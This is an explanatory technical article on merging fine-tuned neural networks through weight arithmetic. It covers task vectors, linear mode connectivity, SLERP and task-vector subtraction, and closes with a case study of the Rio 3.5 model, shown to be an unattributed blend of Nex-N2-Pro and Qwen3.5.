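# Model merging by weight arithmetic: how fine-tuned models are combined, and how merges fail in language and vision-language models

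## What model merging is and when weights can be averaged

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, usually without further training. The weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and they determine its output for a given input. If two networks have the same layout, each weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other, so a merge can average each pair. Whether the averaged network still works depends mostly on where the two networks came from.

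Most merges begin with a *base model*, a network pretrained on a large general collection of text or images. Developers *fine-tune* copies of it by training them further on smaller datasets, such as maths problems or satellite photographs, to improve them at particular tasks. A fine-tuned copy used in a merge is a *parent model* (papers often call it an expert). A parent's *task vector* is its weights minus the base model's, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ₁ is all the parent's weights and θ₀ all the base's. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where they add scaled task vectors to the base model. Plain averaging of two parents is the special case in which each task vector is scaled by one half, since ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ = θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂.

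Many developers publish only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead of the full fine-tuned weights. To make one, the developer freezes each weight matrix W of the base model and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The product BA, times a fixed scale, is the task vector for W, so an adapter can be merged like any other parent model.

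*Retention* measures how much of a parent's ability survives merging, and is the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the parent trained for that task. If a maths parent scores 80% on a test and the merged model scores 72%, retention is 72/80, or 0.90. Ilharco and colleagues call this ratio normalized accuracy. It can overstate a merge's success, because the base model can usually do the task to some extent before fine-tuning. In their experiments on eight image-labelling tasks, the largest base model averaged 64.8% and the parents averaged 94.0%, so a merge that left the base model unchanged would have a retention of about 0.69. In the maths example, if the base model scored 60%, the merge kept 12 of the 20 points that fine-tuning had added.

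People merge models partly because a merged model needs only as much memory and compute to run as one parent, whereas keeping five specialised parents takes five times the memory. Merging also needs no training data, which people who publish fine-tuned weights often don't release, though a few held-out examples help in choosing the coefficients. Many models are available to merge. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, that shared the same BERT-base starting weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models.

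### Merging compared with averaging outputs

An older way to combine models is the ensemble, which keeps every model, runs each one on the input and averages the outputs. If f(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, an ensemble of two models computes ½f(x, θ₁) + ½f(x, θ₂), while the merge computes f(x, ½θ₁ + ½θ₂). Neural networks are nonlinear, so the two results generally differ. An ensemble of k models also needs k times as much computation for each prediction as a single merged model, as Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) note in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*.

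In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one image model 72 times on ImageNet, a standard photograph-labelling benchmark, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and other settings. They then compared the accuracy of several ways of using the 72 resulting models. Their "greedy soup" method goes through the models from best to worst and adds each one to the weight average only if doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out images.

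| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five shifted test sets (%) | Networks to run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 | 1 |
| Average of all weights | 79.97 | 51.45 | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 1 |
| Ensemble of outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 | many |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 | several |

The greedy soup came within 0.2 points of the plain ensemble on both measures, while needing only as much compute to run as one model. The greedy ensemble had a clearer lead over the soup on ImageNet, but not on the shifted test sets, which include sketches and unusual viewpoints. However, all 72 models had learned the same task, which makes them much easier to merge than a maths model and a translation model.

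Mixing weights and mixing outputs can also complement each other. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) mixed the weights of small image classifiers, then mixed their outputs, and got higher test accuracy than from mixing outputs alone. This method still requires running more than one network.

### Why averaging unrelated networks fails

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and most networks contain a function like it. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) returns its input. For x = 3 it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. The first hidden unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes the order in which the network stores them, but it still computes x because addition does not depend on order.

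| | Unit 1, in | Unit 1, out | Unit 2, in | Unit 2, out | Network computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the weights of these two networks, which agree on every input, has produced a network that always outputs zero. An ensemble, which averages their outputs instead, would still return x. Mixing the weights in unequal proportions also shrinks the output. If the swapped network contributes a share λ of the weights and the original contributes 1 − λ, the merged network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, which is 64% of the correct output at λ = 0.1 and 25% at λ = 0.25.

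Real networks can be mismatched in far more ways. A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten units, and these counts multiply across layers. Training from random weights arrives at one of these orders by chance, so unit 17 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that averaging then blends unrelated features.

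### Linear mode connectivity

To test whether two networks can be averaged, researchers measure the loss (the error score that training minimises) at points along the straight line between their weights. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its two ends:

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)), with λ running from 0 to 1.

Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the barrier is close to zero. Researchers often say such networks lie in the same basin, like points on a valley floor that one can walk between without climbing.

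Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" and ran the classic experiment on it in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They made two copies of an image classifier with random weights and trained them on the same images in different random orders. For every network except the smallest, a digit reader, error on the straight line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing, so a shared random start was not enough to keep the copies connected. They then repeated the experiment, training each network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed only the first 2,000 steps, about 3% of training, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. Copies made after that point stayed connected, with error rising by less than two percentage points along the line. Later copies also have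 less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. But the outcome was the same when Frankle and colleagues gave copies of two of the networks a full-length training run after the split.

Fine-tuning two models from the same pretrained weights amounts to splitting one training run very late. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pretrained image models on photographs, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between two models trained from scratch, even from identical random weights. The weights of the fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On the drawings, the distance was 219, compared with 777 for the pair trained from scratch.

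Distance explains part of the effect. Song and Zheng give a standard bound in which the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where the constant L limits how sharply the loss curves. Cutting the distance from 777 to 219 lowers that bound more than twelvefold if the curvature is the same. But on the chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues measured similar distances, 200 and 255, and the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier. The order of the hidden units probably accounts for much of the rest. Pretraining gives each unit a role, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reassign it.

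Models fine-tuned from the same base are usually linearly mode connected, but not always. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned language models on text-classification tasks and found that copies of one base settled in a few separate basins. Reordering the units did not connect these basins, because the matching procedure found the units already in the same order. High learning rates can also move a model out of the shared basin, which is one reason Wortsman and colleagues prefer the greedy soup to averaging every model. These experiments measure connectivity on one task that both networks have learned. When the parents have learned different tasks, a flat loss along the line between them does not rule out *interference*, the drop in performance on one parent's task caused by adding another parent's task vector.

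Networks that share no base can sometimes be averaged too. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders the hidden units of one network to match the other before averaging. This removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on a small image dataset, but only when the networks were very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that enough width allows averaging even without the reordering. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, are harder to average. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering alone often leaves a barrier, and obtained low barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models only by also allowing rotations of the network's internal coordinates.

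*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this to larger models. Directly averaging the weights of two separately trained copies of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, gave a barrier of 4.60. Matching the weights by similarity raised it slightly to 4.75, while learning the transformations for both models lowered it to 0.23. In the usual logarithmic units, a barrier of 4.60 multiplies the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) by about 100, and one of 0.23 multiplies it by about 1.26. The method did not work as well for every model family, and OLMo-7B kept a much higher barrier than a Pythia model of similar size. It also needs text and gradient descent to learn the alignment, so it loses some of the convenience that makes merging attractive. For now, merging in practice still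 requires models that share a common base.

### What the parents must share

Merging combines weights element by element, so the parent models need the same architecture, with the same number of layers and the same shape for every weight tensor (a grid of numbers, such as a matrix). A mismatch causes an immediate error, because software cannot add a matrix with 4,096 columns to one with 5,120.

The other requirements are easier to break without noticing. Two models from different developers may have weights of the same shapes but come from different pretraining runs. Merging them then raises no error but produces a useless model. The Pythia-1B pair above, for example, had identical architectures. It is therefore worth checking exactly which checkpoint each parent started from. An instruction-tuned model and its pretrained original share most of their training and may well average acceptably,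 but they are different checkpoints, and subtracting one rather than the other gives a different task vector.

Mismatched vocabularies cause similar trouble. A language model stores one row of weights for each token, the word or word fragment that it reads as a unit. If two parents have added different special tokens, their tables of these rows may differ in length, which software will detect. The tables may also have the same length but use the same row for different tokens, which makes the average for that row meaningless. Even Li and Shen, whose method does not require a common base, limit it to models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenization.

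Fine-tuning sometimes adds new layers, such as an output layer for a new set of labels, that have no counterpart in the other parent models. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models that need no new layers. They did not test the alternative of merging only the shared weights. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, a survey by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), describes methods that convert models with different architectures to a common one before merging. FuseChat, for instance, first trains copies of a single chat model to imitate several different ones, then merges the copies.

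### Early history

Averaging weights is older than deep learning. Izmailov and colleagues trace averaging along a training trajectory to work by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, and Wolfe's overview *Model Merging* dates the averaging of separate neural networks to the mid-1990s. Much of the modern interest comes from stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018. They kept the learning rate high or cycled it near the end of training, saved the weights at intervals and averaged them. Such training tends to circle the edge of a region of good weights, and the average is closer to the middle. Ten epochs (passes through the data) of this improved ResNet-50 by 0.8 points on ImageNet.

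All of those snapshots came from one training run. Model soups (2022) averaged models from separate runs on the same task. Task arithmetic (preprint in late 2022, conference paper in 2023) combined models fine-tuned for different tasks, which is what most people now mean by merging. At each step the merged networks had less in common, and their compatibility depended more on the base model they shared.

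### Two kinds of vision-language model

Much of the early evidence on merging comes from CLIP and similar models. A CLIP-style model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on pairs of images and captions teaches the model to give an image and its caption similar lists. To label a photograph, the model encodes each candidate label as text ("a photo of a dog") and picks the label whose list is most similar to the image's. New labels require only new text, so copies fine-tuned for different tasks have weights of the same shape, which makes them convenient to merge. These models don't generate text, and experiments on them normally measure classification accuracy.

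A generative vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a *language backbone*. The vision encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model, turns the image into a series of feature vectors. The projector, usually a small network, converts these to the format the backbone uses for its tokens. The backbone takes the converted features and the user's text as input and generates the answer one token at a time.

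Developers generally build the backbone from an existing language model, so it shares a base with every text-only model fine-tuned from that model. Merging in one of those text-only models changes only the backbone, since a text-only model has no vision encoder or projector. When both parents are vision-language models, the prerequisites apply to each part separately. Their backbones can share a base even if their projectors were trained from different random starts, in which case averaging the projectors has the same hidden-unit problem.

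## Adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors

To merge several parent models, a developer multiplies each parent's task vector by a number, its *coefficient*, and adds the results to the base model:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here λ₁ is the coefficient for the first parent, λ₂ for the second, and so on. Researchers call the procedure *task arithmetic*. It handles each weight separately, so a script can do it without running the model. With a single task vector, a coefficient of 1 gives back the parent and a coefficient of 0 gives back the base model. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical study, uses the same formula with a separate coefficient for each task. The coefficients can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

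Plain averaging is the case where every coefficient is 1/n, because the base model then cancels out:

θ₀ + (1/n)(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (1/n)(θₙ − θ₀) = (1/n)(θ₁ + … + θₙ)

The coefficients of a plain average add up to 1. The merge lies between the parents' weighted average and the base model if the sum is less than 1, and beyond that average if the sum is more than 1. For example, eight task vectors with coefficients of 0.3 sum to 2.4, which amounts to adding 0.3 of each parent and subtracting 1.4 times the base model. Tests of linear mode connectivity cover the line between two trained models, so they provide little evidence that a merge so far beyond the average will work.

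### A merge of four weights

Suppose a network has only four weights, and two developers have fine-tuned copies of it, one for task A and one for task B.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Parent A | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Parent B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Task vector A | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Task vector B | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
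| Merge, coefficients of 1 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Merge, coefficients of 0.5 (plain average) | 0.575 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Base model minus task vector A | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Only parent B changed weight 2, so the merge with coefficients of 1 has exactly B's value there, while the plain average keeps half of B's change. The parents moved weight 3 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so both merges return it to its original value and lose whatever each parent had learned there. The parents also moved weights 1 and 4 in opposite directions, but A's changes were larger, so the merge keeps a reduced version of them. Averaging shrinks every change, including the one to weight 2 that had no conflict, without resolving the conflicts in the other weights. Some later methods trim small changes or apply a rule to conflicting signs before adding.

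### Choosing the coefficient

Ilharco and colleagues chose coefficients by testing several values on held-out validation data. The developer builds a merge at each value, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, scores every merge on validation examples from each task, and keeps the best. The final test should use other examples, because the best validation score is partly luck. A very small coefficient leaves the merge close to the base model, while a very large one increases interference and can push the weights into a region where the network works badly on everything.

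Most experiments use one coefficient for all the task vectors, which keeps the search short. Trying 20 values of a shared coefficient takes 20 merges, whereas trying every combination of 20 values for eight coefficients would take 25.6 billion. Other methods learn separate coefficients from data instead of trying every combination.

The score that the search maximises also matters. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) follows the common practice of reporting the highest average accuracy across tasks, but an average can hide a failure. A merge with retention of 0.99 on seven tasks and 0.40 on the eighth still averages about 0.92. Someone who needs all eight skills should check the lowest retention as well as the mean.

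### Spherical interpolation

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, is a popular way to merge two models. Averaging two vectors of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If they are perpendicular and have length 1, their average has length 0.71. SLERP follows an arc between them instead of a straight line, which preserves the length:

SLERP(θ₁, θ₂, t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

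Ω is the angle between the two vectors, and t runs from 0 at the first model to 1 at the second. In the four-weight example, the parents are about 46° apart. Halfway between them, SLERP multiplies each parent by 0.543 rather than 0.5, which gives (0.624, −0.054, 0.109, 0.109), the plain average scaled up by 8.5%.

The angle between real parents is usually much smaller, because their weights are nearly the same as the base model's. If two perpendicular task vectors are each 2% as long as the base model's weight vector, the parents are only about 1.6° apart, and SLERP differs from the plain average by about one part in 10,000. The difference is larger if the developer applies SLERP to the task vectors instead of the full weights. Two perpendicular task vectors of equal length then get coefficients of 0.71 instead of 0.5, but task arithmetic can produce the same merge with a coefficient of 0.71.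 SLERP also takes only two models at a time, so merging more requires a chain of merges, and the result generally depends on their order.

### Early results for addition

Ilharco and colleagues first tested addition on CLIP image classifiers, which are small by current standards. They fine-tuned one copy for each of eight tasks: recognising car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers, and labelling two sets of satellite images. Merging these models in pairs gave an average retention of 0.989. They then merged every subset of the eight task vectors and scored each merge on all eight tasks. The best merge of all eight vectors reached 0.912.

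Adding more task vectors raised the score over all eight tasks, but mainly because fewer tasks were left without a parent. The merge kept a smaller share of each parent's score with eight task vectors than with two. The base models already scored about 0.54 to 0.69, depending on their size, so the merge kept roughly 70% to 80% of the gain from fine-tuning.

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether adding someone else's task vector could improve a language model that was already fine-tuned. They fine-tuned T5-base, a text-to-text model, on four tasks from the GLUE collection of language tests. They then found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, tried adding each one's task vector, and picked the best on validation data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The largest gain was 0.8 points, on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the smallest was 0.2. These gains are small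 for a search through 427 candidates, although the search needed no further training.

Two of their side experiments help with preparing parents for a merge. In one, they fine-tuned the digit model and a satellite-image model at different learning rates. Higher rates hurt the merged model more than they hurt the parents, so a rate that seems harmless from a parent's own test score may still spoil the merge. In the other, they saved task vectors partway through fine-tuning. The vectors soon pointed in nearly their final direction, and merges of two of them stopped improving after a few hundred training steps.

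### Subtracting a task vector

A negative coefficient moves the model away from a parent. To reduce an unwanted behavior, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model to produce it, then subtracts that copy's task vector from the base model. In the four-weight example, subtracting A moves weight 4 to −0.30, as far below its base value as fine-tuning had raised it.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on the same eight image tasks, aiming to make CLIP forget each task without losing accuracy on ImageNet. They also made GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments, subtracted its task vector, and measured the toxicity of 1,000 generated texts with an automatic classifier. The table compares subtraction with three alternatives. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the target data. The random vector has the same size as the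 task vector in each layer but points in an arbitrary direction. The image results are for the largest CLIP model.

| Change to the base model | Accuracy on tasks to forget (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
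| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | – | – | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Subtracted task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent removed the unwanted behaviour by severely damaging the model. Subtraction removed most of it with little damage, and it reduced toxicity more than training on clean comments did. Subtraction and the random vector each lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, and on the two smaller CLIP models their results were within 0.6 points of each other. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from how far the weights moved rather than from which tasks were subtracted.

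Subtracting a task vector with a larger coefficient makes the model forget more of the target task but also does more damage to its other abilities, so methods can be compared fairly only at the same level of damage. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* therefore reports the lowest target accuracy each method reaches while keeping at least 95% of the model's performance on a control task. The models in the 2022 image results meet that condition, since they kept 96% to 97% of their ImageNet accuracy. But low target accuracy does not prove that a model has lost the underlying knowledge, and further fine-tuning might quickly restore its performance. This limits how far developers can rely on subtraction for safety.

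### Analogies

Addition and subtraction together can stand in for training data that a developer lacks. If A is to B as C is to D, the formula estimates the task vector for D from the other three:

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The developer fine-tunes one model to classify the Amazon reviews and two more to model the text of reviews, one for each site. Subtracting the Amazon text vector from the Yelp text vector estimates how the two sites' language differs. Adding that difference to the Amazon classifier's task vector gives an estimated task vector for a Yelp classifier.

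Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of T5, from Yelp to Amazon and from Amazon to Yelp, with one coefficient for the classifier's task vector and another for the two text vectors. With T5-base and Amazon as the target, a classifier trained only on Yelp labels scored 90.8%, the analogy 92.7%, and a classifier trained on Amazon labels 93.2%. In all six comparisons, the analogy scored higher than the classifier trained on the other dataset's labels. It closed between a fifth and four-fifths of the gap to training on the target's own labels, which was at most 2.5 points.

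They also applied the formula to images. To recognise sketches of lions, for instance, they combined task vectors for sketched dogs, real lions and real dogs. Across four such groups of images and three CLIP models, this raised accuracy over the base model by an average of 3.4 points, about as much as training on 100 labelled examples.

### Why adding weights can work

The formula does not guarantee a working model, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, and task vector B changes many of the weights that task A relies on. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the damage is often small.

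**Perpendicular task vectors.** Ilharco and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their CLIP task vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Most pairs were close to 0, except those from related tasks, such as the two sets of satellite images. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that task vectors add up with little interference because they are nearly perpendicular. The two task vectors in the four-weight example have a cosine similarity of −0.36, so each partly undoes the other.

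Song and Zheng go further and say that addition relies critically on different tasks' knowledge occupying nearly perpendicular subspaces. This is a weak assumption because any two unrelated changes would be expected to have low similarity. Two random directions in a space of 100 million dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Low similarity also doesn't make a change harmless. The random vector in the forgetting experiment was almost certainly perpendicular to everything CLIP had learned, but it still lowered CLIP's ImageNet score by 2.6 points.

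Task vectors can interfere even when they are perpendicular, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the task vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, which are perpendicular. If task A includes the input (1, 1), adding B's task vector changes the model's output on that input by 1, as much as A's own task vector does. Task A is protected when B's change has no effect on the model's outputs for A's inputs, and the angle between the task vectors does not determine whether that is so.

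**Weight disentanglement.** Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this requirement into a definition. For an input x from task A, adding B's task vector should make no difference:

f(x, θ₀ + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x, θ₀ + λ_Aτ_A)

The same should hold for task B with the roles reversed, and the merged model should behave like the base model on inputs from neither task. A network with *weight disentanglement* meets these conditions because its output splits into parts, each of which depends on one task vector and is zero on the other tasks' inputs.

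One possible reason for this behaviour is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly, in which case the effects of two task vectors on the output add. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing each fine-tuned CLIP network with its linear approximation around the base model, using the same fine-tuned weights. Merges of these linear versions were markedly less accurate than ordinary merges, so linearity alone does not explain why addition works. The linear versions were worse at the individual tasks, but they interfered less when merged, keeping a larger share of their parents' accuracy, and they were better at forgetting by subtraction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models in the linear approximation from the start, which makes the parents better suited to merging.

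Weight disentanglement describes success precisely more than it explains it, because researchers still have to measure whether a given network has this property. It also assumes that each task has a separate set of inputs, which is reasonable for satellite photographs and handwritten digits but less so for language models, where a request for a program that solves an equation belongs to both coding and maths.

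**Task vectors as training steps.** Crisostomi's thesis considers a parent model fine-tuned on task A with a single gradient step over the whole dataset. The task vector is then −η∇L_A(θ₀), where η is the learning rate and ∇L_A is the gradient of task A's loss. Adding the task vector for task B, produced the same way, gives −η(∇L_A(θ₀) + ∇L_B(θ₀)), which is exactly the step that joint training on both tasks would take.

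The equality assumes one training step from the same starting point. With more training it becomes an approximation, because the parents' weights differ after the first step and their later gradients are computed at different points. The early part of fine-tuning may matter most, which fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that task vectors soon settle on a direction. The account also suggests that addition is limited when two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions, because joint training can keep adjusting the weights until it finds a compromise, but merging cannot.

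**Composing log-probabilities.** A 2026 account concerns language models specifically. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine models by running all of them and adding up how far each parent's log-probabilities differ from the base model's:

log p_combined = log p_base + (log p_A − log p_base) + (log p_B − log p_base) + constant

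The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same form as task arithmetic with coefficients of 1, but uses log-probabilities instead of weights.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the combination with models that copy text. The base model copies its input unchanged, parent A replaces every letter A with B, and parent B replaces every C with D. Where the input has an A, parent B agrees with the base model, so its term is zero and parent A determines the output. Where the input has a C, the reverse happens. The combination therefore makes both replacements, although no model had learned to do both. They prove that this works whenever each parent differs from the base model only in its own part of the output. They extend the proof to multi-step reasoning by assuming that at most one special skill applies at each step.

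Adding weights gives exactly the same result as adding outputs only if the models are linear and each parent changes different output coordinates. For real networks, Kumar and colleagues rely on the analogy with weight disentanglement and do not prove that adding a transformer's weights has the same effect as adding its log-probabilities. They tested the log-probability method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with one parent fine-tuned for maths and another for coding. The first two tests in the table are maths and the other two are coding.

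| Test | Base model | Maths parent | Coding parent | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

The combination beat the coding parent on both coding tests and kept 82% and 95% of the maths parent's scores. Under the theory's main assumption, the maths parent should have matched the base model on code, but it scored 13.4 on HumanEval+ against the base model's 3.7. This overlap between maths and coding skills may be why the combination beat the coding parent, so tasks that share skills can help each other as well as interfere. Combining more than two parents made the text much worse, because the combined model became inconsistent about when to stop writing. Kumar and colleagues tested only one base model and ran no strong comparison with weight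 merging.

### The case of Rio 3.5

In June 2026 IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's IT company, released the language model Rio 3.5 Open 397B. The original model card, copied in Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", an open model from Alibaba. The card credited no other model's weights.

On 14 June the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI disputed this in an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The post, by the GitHub user 00INDEX, described Rio's weights as a direct blend of about 0.6 of Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro, and 0.4 of Qwen3.5. Nex-AGI had itself made Nex-N2-Pro by further training Qwen3.5, as the model card for Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* explains. The blend is therefore task arithmetic with a single task vector:

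0.6 θ_Nex + 0.4 θ_Qwen = θ_Qwen + 0.6 (θ_Nex − θ_Qwen)

The merge uses Qwen3.5 as the base model, Nex-N2-Pro as the only other parent, and a coefficient of 0.6. It therefore applies a weaker version of the changes that Nex-AGI trained, without adding a second skill.

#### Testing whether a model is a merge

A blend of two models leaves a clear trace in the weights. If Rio is Qwen3.5 plus a fraction α of Nex-AGI's task vector, every weight in Rio must lie the same fraction of the way from Qwen3.5 to Nex-N2-Pro:

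θ_Rio − θ_Qwen ≈ α (θ_Nex − θ_Qwen)

The four-weight example shows how to check this. Suppose someone publishes a model with weights (0.62, −0.20, 0.07, 0.18). Subtracting the base model leaves (0.12, 0, −0.03, 0.18), which is 0.6 times task vector A at every position. Separate training would be very unlikely to produce that pattern over four weights, and even less likely to produce it over 397 billion.

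AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a software developer's review of the evidence, gives Nex-AGI's measurements for several parts of the network. α ranged only from 0.571 to 0.586, which Nex-AGI rounded to 0.6. The cosine fit, which would be 1 if the two sides of the formula pointed in the same direction, ranged from 0.984 to 0.993. Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors for unrelated tasks had cosines near 0, so independent training is not a plausible explanation for these numbers. Between 1% and 3% of the squared length of Rio's difference from Qwen3.5 lies off the line. Rounding when the merged weights were saved might account for some of this, but the measurements alone cannot rule out a little extra training.

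Nex-AGI also asked the model 120 questions about its identity, after removing a built-in instruction in IplanRIO's service that told the model it was Rio. The model named "Nex" in 95 answers (79.2%) and "Rio" in none. This is weaker evidence than the weights, because a model can pick up another model's name by training on its outputs, but it illustrates how a merge at 0.6 can carry over a very specific habit from a parent.

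#### What the benchmark scores can tell

IplanRIO then confirmed the merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 in a corrected model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. It added that the final model had also gone through on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. By this account, IplanRIO had uploaded the merged weights by mistake instead of the distilled ones. It apologised and promised to upload the correct model as soon as possible.

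The reply establishes where the published weights came from, but it is still unclear which weights produced the scores on the original card. The table compares some of those scores with Nex-AGI's own. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, the next three benchmarks test software engineering, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The last column gives Rio's gain over Qwen3.5 as a share of Nex-N2-Pro's gain.

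| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 80% |
| DeepSWE | 6.0 | 23.0 | 33.6 | 62% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 109% |

If IplanRIO tested the merged weights, adding 60% of a task vector produced more than 60% of the gain on each of these benchmarks, which would help anyone choosing a coefficient. If it tested the distilled model, the scores reflect both the merge and the extra training, and nobody can separate their effects without the missing weights.

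The gap between Rio and Nex-N2-Pro is also uncertain, because the two organisations reported different scores for the same models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Rio's original card lists GPT-5.5 at 78.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 67.9, while Nex-AGI lists them at 83.4 and 72.0. These differences of 5.2 and 4.1 points are about as large as the 4.5-point gap, so Rio and Nex-N2-Pro might have scored about the same under identical test conditions.

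The dispute was more about credit than permission. Both parent models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them if they keep the copyright and attribution notices. AkitaOnRails points out that IplanRIO released the merged model under the MIT licence, which could not remove those obligations. A developer who publishes a merge should therefore list every parent and the coefficients, and check each parent's licence. Listing the exact files tested would also have resolved the question that IplanRIO's correction left open.

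## Reducing conflict between task vectors

Task arithmetic adds task vectors entry by entry, even where they conflict. Most attempts to improve on it assume that interference has three main sources. First, parents may change the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel, as at weights 1, 3 and 4 of the four-weight example. Second, the changes may differ greatly in size, so one parent, or a pattern shared by several, dominates the sum. Third, fine-tuning moves almost every weight, so each task vector contains many small changes that carry little information about its own task but still alter weights that other parents rely on.

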